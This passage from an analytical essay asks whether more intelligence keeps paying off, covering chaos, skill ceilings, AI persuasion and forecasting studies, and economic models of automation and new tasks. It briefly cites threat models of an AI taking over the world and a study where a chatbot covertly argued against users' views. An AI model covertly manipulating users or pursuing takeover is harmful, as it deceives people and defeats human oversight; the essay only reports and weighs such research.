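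But irrigation works only if the farmer has water and notices the drought in time. Corrections have to keep up with the errors. In the pinball example, the uncertainty grows fivefold with each bounce, so whatever its strategy, a controller needs at least log₂ 5 (about 2.3) bits of new information per bounce to keep the ball on course indefinitely.

The reply also fails where the available interventions are too weak or nobody knows where to apply them. One of the critics argues that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, a flap somewhere else must be able to stop one, but finding the right flap would require the forecast that chaos rules out. The critic's fallback, changing taxes and insurance so that fewer people build on exposed coasts, is more practical because it works whichever storm arrives. Steering also doesn't help when the task is only to forecast, such as saying today whether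 it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. In a contest, the other side can make corrections too.

Chaos therefore sets firm limits on some tasks, but that doesn't establish how common those tasks are. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that if unpredictability made planning impossible, it would rule out successful human planning too. Showing that greater intelligence has little left to gain would require showing that people have already found most of the world's predictable patterns and that there is no way around the unpredictable parts. The pinball calculation shows neither, and the AI weather models suggest that at least some useful patterns were still there to find.

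## Do most real-world tasks have low skill ceilings?

Even where chaos isn't an obstacle, greater intelligence may gain little because people already do a task about as well as anyone could. Sceptics often use tic-tac-toe as an example. A superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at it, so perhaps it couldn't do much better than a trained professional at most jobs. The analogy holds only for jobs that share three features of the game. Perfect play is easy to learn, the opponent can play perfectly too, and players can do nothing except mark squares. A job that lacks any of these features may leave room for someone to do better.

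Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, make the most testable version of the argument. The two Princeton computer scientists expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They think there are few mental tasks, like chess, where human limits allow AI to far outperform people. In many others, they argue, much of the error is inherent in the task, and trained people are already close to the best possible result. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

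*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, argues that events have already falsified these predictions or soon will. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, still defends the framework, but makes an exception for a future break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Better AI can't raise a task's low skill ceiling, so the framework probably depends at least as much on slow adoption and the limits of today's AI as on the ceilings of tasks.

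### Knowledge, experiments and long-range plans

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a different reason for doubt in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in 2023. A chess program can improve just by computing more, because the game has simple rules and no hidden information, but inventing a product or running a company takes knowledge that computing alone can't supply. Lee imagines a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Reading another 180 wouldn't make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she already knows. Lee suspected that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason.

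In mathematics, by contrast, the AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 had learned from human writing but found proofs that no human had written. However, a computer can check a proof without contact with the physical world, so this doesn't answer Lee's other argument, which is about trial and error. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Armies often discover that their plans were wrong only when the battle starts, and companies discover what customers want by trying to sell it to them.

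One of Lee's readers objected that chess isn't so different. Programs can't search it to the end either, so they rely on rough judgements learned from experience. That is true, but AlphaZero got its experience by playing itself at enormous speed, and nobody can test filaments or fight battles that way.

Lee also put his argument to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* imagines an AI inventing microscopic machines to take over the world. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer could choose a design that doesn't depend on uncertain measurements, just as Lego bricks fit together without anyone measuring them. Existing knowledge can also reduce the number of tests needed. If exactly one of Edison's 1,600 materials had worked, testing them in random order would have taken about 800 attempts on average. Someone who could use known melting points and electrical resistances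 to narrow the list to 16 would have needed eight or nine.

Bostrom seems right that intelligence can replace some experiments. But somebody first had to measure data such as melting points, and existing knowledge may do little to narrow the options to test when the question is whether customers will like something unfamiliar.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a middle position in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He treats intelligence as one of several inputs, less helpful when another is scarce. Experiments take time, data may not exist, some systems are chaotic, and laws or people's habits can hold up a good idea. Amodei expects that many of these obstacles can eventually be overcome with more intelligence, for instance by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow trials. He predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

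Amodei's prediction would mean roughly a tenfold acceleration in biology. If a tenth of the work had to run at its old speed, tenfold would be the limit even if the rest took no time, and AI would have to shorten that slow tenth to go faster. The prediction therefore already assumes that at most about a tenth of the work has to run at its old speed.

In a 2022 essay about whether AI could take over the world by playing "3-dimensional chess", the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that better information processing helps less the further ahead a plan reaches, because the world is so unpredictable. They add that successful politicians and company bosses are rarely the cleverest people. They also expect people to have AI tools for short tasks such as programming, so an AI with its own long-term plan would have to outdo people who use these tools, rather than people without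 them.

Suppose one planner's foresight raises the chance of a good decision about next year by 40 percentage points, another's raises it by 20, and each advantage halves with every further year. The gap between them is 20 points for next year but only 1.25 points for the fifth year, so a five-year plan hardly benefits from the better planner. But if both can decide again every year, the better planner has a 20-point advantage each time, and the benefits may build up.

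Barak and Edelman give a good reason to doubt elaborate long-range schemes, but repeated short-range decisions can still reward ability. They answer that people's tools would close the short-range gap. That depends on who has the better tools, which is a separate question from whether the task has a ceiling.

### Ways to win at chess that aren't chess moves

Arbital takes the opposite view, that almost all real-world tasks are or may be rich domains. A rich domain is too large and irregular for us to search fully, and we can't easily rule out surprising ways to reach a goal in it. Even tic-tac-toe, which isn't rich as a set of rules, becomes rich when two people play it in a room. Someone determined to win a real game of chess could choose moves that exploit the opponent's psychology, distract, bribe or drug the opponent, move a piece while nobody was looking, or pay off the referee. A more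 exotic option is to get onto the internet by making a badly designed circuit act as a radio.

The radio example is less far-fetched than it sounds. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment that used an evolutionary program to produce a circuit that generated a regular signal. One of the resulting circuits was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The researchers hadn't thought to rule out this solution, and the program found it without any understanding of radio.

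The weak step in the argument is the inference from "many options exist" to "a smarter agent will find better ones". Most items on the chess list take no special intelligence. An average player could bribe the referee, but conscience, cost or the risk of getting caught usually prevents it. Such options can raise the ceiling for an unscrupulous player without favoring cleverer players.

Even when finding options takes intelligence, the gain depends on how their values vary. Suppose an agent examines some options at random and takes the best. The table gives the average value of its choice under three assumptions. In the last column, each time the value doubles, the share of options worth at least that much falls to a quarter.

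| Options examined | Values spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Values on a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | A few options worth far more than the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 56.1 |

An agent that can examine a hundred times as many options gains almost nothing in the first case but does about ten times as well in the last. Both worlds have as many options as anyone could want, so we can't tell which one we live in by counting options.

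The definition of a rich domain also describes our knowledge of the domain rather than the domain itself. We may be unable to prove that no better strategy exists even when none does. For safety, it makes sense to assume that a much smarter agent might surprise us, and Arbital recommends only that we assign this a probability of at least one in three when the agent has real-world options. Estimating how much more that agent would achieve requires evidence from particular tasks.

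### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy issues by text with either an AI system or a human persuader. They measured people's agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and compared the change with that of people who had chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

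| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

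These results contradict the general idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy. Giving away some of a £1 bonus comes closer, but it is a small sacrifice for a cause that many people are glad to support. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on behaviour, but acts such as signing a petition require little sacrifice too. A proper test would need something like a scam, which ethics committees would probably not approve. It might also measure a different skill. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving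 them.

The AI's lead came mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. This partly supports the sceptics, although producing so many relevant claims so quickly is itself an ability that people lack.

Most of the effect also wore off. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of it remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

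Ordinary life gives a persuader fewer chances than an experiment does. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For some, it covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. This moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment had no human persuaders and didn't involve persuading anyone to act against their interests, so it doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction either. But it supports their broader view that laboratory results can greatly overstate the effect on society. It remains unclear whether covert persuasion has a low ceiling or the chatbot had too few chances to argue its case.

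In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in the 2026 US midterm elections and found hardly any. In one campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. Even if the chatbot had moved everyone who replied by 13 points, the average change among all contacted voters would have been about 0.2 points. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that average to about 0.4, while getting 10% of voters to reply instead would raise it to 1.3. Being better at argument adds little here because so few voters reply. A smarter agent might gain more by finding ways to get more replies, which is a different task with its own ceiling.

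A reader commenting on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, suggests another reason why persuasion is hard. People whose goals conflict with the persuader's notice what is getting in their way and change their behaviour. If so, the best strategy keeps changing. That could limit anyone's results at a given moment, so limited results wouldn't show that trained people have already found the best approach.

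### Forecasting

Forecasting tournaments test Narayanan and Kapoor's other prediction more directly. The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the AI team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Round | AI team's score |
|---|---|
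| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last gap is far too small to count as a win for the professionals, though four of them individually beat every AI system. Other results are at least as good for AI. According to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI had probably matched skilled people on the institute's own test. On 20 August an AI system led Metaculus's main summer tournament with 661 points, and the best human had 621. A year earlier de Neufville, who also works with an AI forecasting company, had thought that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. AI's success with open mathematical problems helped to change his mind.

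Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, as they worded it, has held so far, because a tie with a team of professionals isn't a clear win for AI. These tournaments also include questions outside geopolitics. But AI went from far behind to level in about a year, and a tie alone doesn't show whether it is passing human level or has stopped there.

Scores near the ceiling are also hard to tell apart. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts q, the average penalty is

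p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Nobody can avoid the first part of the penalty, which is 0.24 for an event with a 60% chance. Someone who says 70% instead of 60% gets an average penalty of 0.25, only 0.01 worse. It would take nearly 400 such questions for that difference to be twice the typical effect of luck. A ten-point error could still matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure a ship or start a war.

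As with life outcomes, the unavoidable part depends on what a forecaster can find out, and some subjects are designed to be hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* points out that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched, because few people would watch a sport they could predict. A small lead in forecasting sport is therefore weak evidence about how much room there is to improve forecasts of wars or new products.

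Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer some evidence that it is possible to forecast better than the human crowd. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI forecaster that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on one such market. The market's prices must have left a lot to gain, but the profits show only that other bettors made mistakes, and such profits should shrink as more good forecasters join.

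The best forecasters were also far from the ceiling when predicting AI progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2026. AI solved one in September. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress year after year, and people and machines can agree closely while making the same mistake.

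Alexander also reports that AI is probably still worse than the best people at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying these questions with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position. If one side won 600 of 1,000 replays, the best forecast from that position would be about 60%, and the unavoidable penalty would be about 0.24. Researchers could then measure how far forecasters fall short of the best possible score, instead of only comparing them with each other.

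### Predicting who will reoffend

Software seems to have levelled off near human performance at predicting crime from court records. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used the records of 1,000 defendants in Florida to test COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years about 65% of the time. Groups of 20 people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant and voted, were right 67% of the time, as was a simple formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

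COMPAS can draw on up to 137 facts about a defendant, so the tie suggests that most of them add little. In the Fragile Families Challenge, too, elaborate models barely beat one with four variables. But in a 2020 study, Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that people did worse than the software when they didn't learn after each case whether they had been right. The ceiling also applies only to prediction from these records.

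### How to recognise a low ceiling

Experts who agree with each other and usually tie may be close to a ceiling, as in correspondence chess. The case is stronger if extra time, practice or teammates don't improve their results. But both signs can mislead. In persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI outscored the elite debaters by more than four points, even though the debaters hardly differed in skill and two four-hour coaching sessions raised their score by only one point, which could have been chance.

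A human plateau is weak evidence of a low skill ceiling because people share the same limits. They type at similar speeds, can keep only a few things in mind at once, and have a few decades to learn. They would level off at about the same point whether the ceiling was just above them or far higher. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that claims about human limits can prove badly wrong, using the example of chess, which people had played for centuries before computers surpassed them.

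Ties are better evidence of a low skill ceiling when the agents are very different. A crowd of untrained people, a commercial program and a two-variable formula have little in common, so their similar results on the Florida records probably reflect a limit in the records. Ties between language models and people are weaker evidence, because the models learn from human writing and may level off at the skill it shows.

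Enlarging a team of forecasters can test for a skill ceiling only if the new members are as good as the existing ones and have different information or methods. On Metaculus, a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12 points below the professionals and did far worse than the team of the top ten. Most of the extra members were weaker, so this result isn't evidence for or against a ceiling.

A proven bound is the strongest sign that a task has a skill ceiling. In 1948 Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which data can be sent reliably through a noisy channel, such as a radio link. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed a code that, according to their calculations, would need only about 0.1% more power than the minimum set by Shannon's limit. Even a much smarter engineer could save almost no power by designing a better code for that channel. But the engineer could still improve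 on the system by adding antennas, using another frequency or finding a way to send less data, because Shannon's proof covers only the channel as he described it.

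## Does the economy keep creating new tasks that reward more intelligence?

Even if most individual tasks have low skill ceilings, greater intelligence could keep bringing gains if the economy keeps adding new tasks. But some of those tasks must need more ability than the old ones, and somebody must want the better results. A second car wash creates new jobs, but a highly intelligent worker would hardly wash cars any better than anyone else.

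### New job titles since 1940

The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to classify the jobs people write on census forms. When staff keep finding a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000 and "sommelier" in 2010. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared successive editions of the index, each with about 35,000 job titles, and discarded additions that only reworded an old title.

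By one estimate, about 60% of US workers in 2018 had jobs with titles added since 1940. The share was 74% among professionals and 46% among production workers. The Census Bureau doesn't count the people with each title, so these figures are based on the assumption that workers are spread evenly across the titles within an occupation. If an occupation employs a million people and 120 of its 200 titles are new, 600,000 of those people are counted as having new titles. In a check against 1940 records, the number of workers with new titles rose less than one for one with the share of titles that were new, so the 60% may be somewhat too high.

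Some new titles also describe work that people already did. People recommended wine in restaurants long before 2010, but too few did it for the index to list the job separately.

Autor and colleagues also compared the text of US patents with job titles and descriptions of what workers do. New job titles tended to appear in occupations whose products or services the patented inventions improved, as solar cells did for electricians. Inventions that did workers' tasks for them, such as automatic mail sorters, reduced employment without bringing new titles. Automating a task therefore doesn't seem to create a new task to replace it in the same occupation.

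*The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) gives a reason why new tasks might still keep pace with automation across the whole economy. Suppose there are 100 tasks and machines do 60. Each year engineers automate two more, while inventors replace two of the oldest automated tasks with new ones that people do better. People then always have 40 tasks. The balance can correct itself because automation raises productivity more than wages. This makes labour relatively cheap, so Acemoglu and Restrepo expect new tasks for people to become more profitable for firms.

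If machines are cheap enough compared with wages in the long run, the balance fails and firms automate everything. The model also assumes that people have an advantage in new tasks. An AI that learned new work as quickly as people do would remove that advantage, even if new tasks kept appearing.

### Can recombination supply new goods forever?

Many inventions combine older ones, as the printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, 161,700 sets of three and about 75 million sets of five. The total number of sets of every size is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

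Useful combinations of ideas can be combined again to make new ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a case where researchers start with 100 ideas, try every pair, and find 1% of the pairs useful. The table continues the calculation for six rounds.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 61 |
| 3 | 210 | 10,919 | 109 |
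| 4 | 319 | 28,776 | 288 |
| 5 | 607 | 133,200 | 1,332 |
| 6 | 1,939 | 1,694,970 | 16,950 |

But somebody has to test the pairs. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares research to an agricultural station that crosses existing plants to breed better ones. If the station could test 500 crosses a year, the first round would take ten years and the sixth about 3,400. Weitzman concludes that growth depends less on how many ideas we can generate than on how many we can turn into something usable. Intelligence would still help, because a breeder who could predict which tenth of the crosses to try would need only a tenth of the fields.

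The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for whatever is one step away from what already exists. Smartphones were not in the adjacent possible of 1850, because nobody had yet invented the telephone, radio or semiconductors. Each invention brings others within reach, so the adjacent possible can grow as people explore it. Kauffman also helped build a model (Koppl, Devereaux et al., 2018) in which people make new goods by combining or modifying old ones. In the model, change is slow for a very long time and then is certain to take off. Koppl and colleagues use this pattern to explain the Industrial Revolution as the result of a process at least 200,000 years old.

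A huge number of combinations doesn't guarantee good ones. When the economist Paul Romer presented such counts at a seminar, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) addresses this objection by treating the quality of each recipe as a random draw and assuming that the economy uses only the best recipe found so far.

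If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2ᴺ recipes. Suppose their qualities follow an exponential distribution, a standard example of a thin-tailed distribution, in which outstanding recipes are extremely rare. The best of K recipes then has a quality of about ln K on a suitable scale, so the best of all 2ᴺ recipes has a quality of about N × ln 2, or 0.69N.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Quality of the best recipe |
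|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 |
| 20 | About a million | 13.9 |
| 40 | About a trillion | 27.7 |
| 80 | About 10²⁴ | 55.5 |

Doubling the ingredients doubles the best quality, so if the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, productivity does too. With a bell curve, productivity grows at half that rate. Some distributions with slightly thicker tails give growth that keeps speeding up, while some with thinner tails give only a fixed gain each year instead of a fixed percentage. If quality had an upper limit, growth would stop near it. Nobody knows which distribution describes real inventions.

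Testing also takes very little effort in Jones's model. Researchers who add a 41st ingredient learn the quality of another trillion recipes, with effort that depends on the number of ingredients rather than the number of recipes. Weitzman's breeding station could never test combinations as fast as they multiplied. Jones's model therefore shows that growth can continue even when successes are rare, provided that researchers can find them without testing every recipe.

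Patents give mixed evidence about whether new combinations of technologies are running low. Jones cites a finding that the share of US patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to over 75% in recent decades. But *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) found that the connections between technologies in patents have become less novel since the 1950s. The two results probably rest on different measures of novelty. Clancy warns that researchers can exhaust the pool of ideas unless they also discover new kinds of connection. In Teng's model of drug companies, by contrast, increasing recombination is enough to sustain growth.

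### How growth stays steady while ideas get more expensive

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split growth into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For nearly half a century, the number of transistors on a computer chip grew by about 35% a year, doubling roughly every two years. But each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by nearly 7% a year. Growth stayed steady only because the industry kept adding researchers.

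Bloom and colleagues tested whether new technologies, such as electricity after steam, keep research across the US economy as productive as ever, even if each technology runs into diminishing returns. They found that new technologies had not prevented a decline. Since the 1930s, research effort had grown 23-fold, while research productivity had fallen to about 1/41 of its starting level.

The result depends on measuring growth in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds 2,000 if it starts with 2,000, and 2 billion if it starts with 2 billion. By the number of transistors added, 18 times as many researchers achieve a million times as much. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

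Progress can therefore continue indefinitely even as research productivity falls, but only if research effort keeps growing. If productivity falls by 5% a year, steady growth requires research effort to double about every 14 years. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling forever, but AI researchers could extend the trend for as long as computing power and better methods allow.

### Is there a most complex task?

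Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, ask what happens to wages as machines take on harder work. They break all human work into small, unchanging tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by how much computing a machine needs for each task. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. People can do all the tasks, and the economy needs some of each.

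While many tasks still require people, labour is scarce and wages are high. More automation at first raises wages, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks while machines do the rest. But those tasks eventually become so few that some people have to compete with machines. With K units of capital and L of labour, this happens when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K/(K + L)

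With equal amounts of capital and labour, the threshold is 50%. With ten times as much capital as labour, it is about 91%. Past the threshold, a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. Saving can delay this point, because more capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

The long-run result depends on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines reach it in finite time and wages collapse. If not, some tasks always remain for people. In the first scenario below, for example, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by 1% a year but never reaches zero.

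| Simulated scenario | Maximum complexity? | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No | Keep rising, with output growing by about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Yes | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Full automation in 5 years | Yes | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation that leaves some very hard tasks | No | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

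An endless supply of harder tasks doesn't protect wages if automation moves too fast. With the values used in the simulations, wages eventually collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year. They also collapse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, since investment then can't keep up with automation.

Korinek and Suh argue that task complexity has a maximum because the human brain has finite computing power. In a 2023 article, Korinek notes that the idea of unlimited complexity fits economic experience since the Industrial Revolution. But a maximum that is still some way off would also fit that experience, just as the Hex programs improved steadily until shortly before perfect play.

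The model's limit applies to tasks that people can do, not to harder tasks that only machines could do. After full automation in the 20-year scenario, wages stagnate but output grows by 18% a year, because machines can build more machines. A collapse in wages would therefore show only that people were no longer the main suppliers of intelligence, not that greater intelligence had stopped bringing gains.

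### Growth without new tasks

An economy might not need new tasks to keep growing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where the list of useful work is fixed and AI can eventually do all of it. The economy can't keep growing unless "bottleneck" work, which likely includes energy production, also expands or becomes ever more valuable. It can grow without more "supplementary" work, which perhaps includes literature and hospitality.

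Once AI does all the bottleneck work, output eventually grows as fast as computing power. People can still earn wages, but never more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them, so their share of total income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo also assumes that AI methods stop improving at some point. From then on, output grows by adding machines that are no cleverer than the existing ones.

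Until that happens, the slowest tasks can hold back all the others, as slow experiments could in Amodei's forecast for biology. If writing software took two of every 100 hours of work, even infinitely fast programmers would raise output by only about 2%. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) calls such slow tasks "weak links". In their preliminary model, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues historical patterns. If the whole economy instead improves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, when AI removes the last weak links.

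The critics mostly dispute how soon that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% a year by 2040, but predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

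When every task is essential, adding a task can reduce output, because it creates another possible weak link. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat most inventions as better ways of doing old tasks. For example, driving a satellite-guided tractor is a new job, but it performs the old task of tilling the soil, which farmers first did by hand and then with an ox and plough.

### Does new work need more intelligence?

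The census titles show the same problem. Korinek and Suh point out that "prompt engineering", writing instructions for AI systems, is a new job that recombines old mental operations: deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. New jobs could keep appearing forever without requiring any new basic abilities. An agent that had mastered the existing ones would find the new jobs routine.

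New work has not moved steadily towards harder tasks either. Between 1940 and 1980, much of it was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Autor and colleagues found that since then, new work for college graduates has been mainly in the professions, while new work for people without a degree has been mainly in low-paid personal and health services. Pay and education are also poor measures of how much a job would benefit from greater ability. A nail technician needs training, but customers may not notice if a good one gets better.

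Complexity for a machine differs from difficulty for a person. Walking over rough ground takes a lot of computing but little human effort, whereas computers do arithmetic easily. Korinek and Suh's hardest remaining tasks might therefore be ones that any healthy adult can do, and an unlimited supply of them wouldn't necessarily reward exceptional intelligence.

The strongest case for growing returns to intelligence comes from research, where each further gain takes more work. The most demanding decisions could also be the last to be automated, which would make them the weak links that limit progress. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) observes that computers can do huge calculations almost instantly, but people must still decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Better judgement about these choices could become more valuable as the other steps get faster.

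### Would anyone pay for better results?

Even when better performance is possible, people may not want it. Someone with normal eyesight can distinguish details about 0.09 mm apart on a phone held 30 cm away, or about 290 pixels per inch. Engineers can make much sharper screens, but most users would hardly see the difference.

People's wants can level off in one area and grow in another. As people get richer, they spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on things like travel and health care. Some new job titles in the census, such as "drama therapist", seem to reflect changing tastes and incomes more than new technology. Demand also affects where new work appears. Autor and colleagues found that competition from Chinese imports made new titles appear more slowly in the affected occupations, while population changes that raised demand made them appear faster in others.

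John Maynard Keynes thought wants might run out more broadly. In 1930 he predicted that living standards in advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that people might then work only 15 hours a week. Incomes have risen about as much as he expected, but full-time employees still work more than twice that. This is evidence against wants running out so soon, though people may also keep working to pay for housing or to keep up with their neighbours.

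Unlimited output could also bring a limited benefit. Korinek and Suh's simulations use a setting for how quickly extra consumption loses value that, in the standard formula, makes the benefit of consuming an amount c equal to −1/c. Going from 1 to 2 raises the benefit by 0.5, going from 2 to 4 raises it by 0.25, and no amount of consumption raises it above zero. Endless economic growth is therefore compatible with a ceiling on human satisfaction. This doesn't prove that such a ceiling exists, because economists choose these formulas mainly to match how people save and take risks.

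Keynes thought that the desire to feel superior to other people, unlike other needs, might be insatiable. In 1976 the economist Fred Hirsch used the term "positional goods" for things whose value depends on having more or better than others, such as a top job or the house with the best view. Competition for these goods can keep demand for ability high without creating anything of equal value.

Suppose ten equally able applicants compete for a job worth $100,000 more than their next-best option, and each applicant's chance of winning equals their share of what all ten spend on coaching. In Gordon Tullock's 1980 model, a standard one for such contests, each spends $9,000. Together they spend $90,000, yet each has the same one-in-ten chance they would have had by drawing lots. If AI made everyone's coaching twice as effective, neither the spending nor the chances would change. But if only one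 applicant had the better coaching and everyone spent the same as before, that applicant's chance would rise to 2 in 11, or about 18%.

Each applicant therefore has a reason to want a smarter coach, even when the applicants as a group gain nothing, just as each country in an arms race has a reason to want better weapons. Some of this competition has useful side effects, for example if the coaching also makes people better at the job. But the coaches' fees count as economic output either way, so we can't use growth in spending on intelligence to work out how much of that spending makes people better off.
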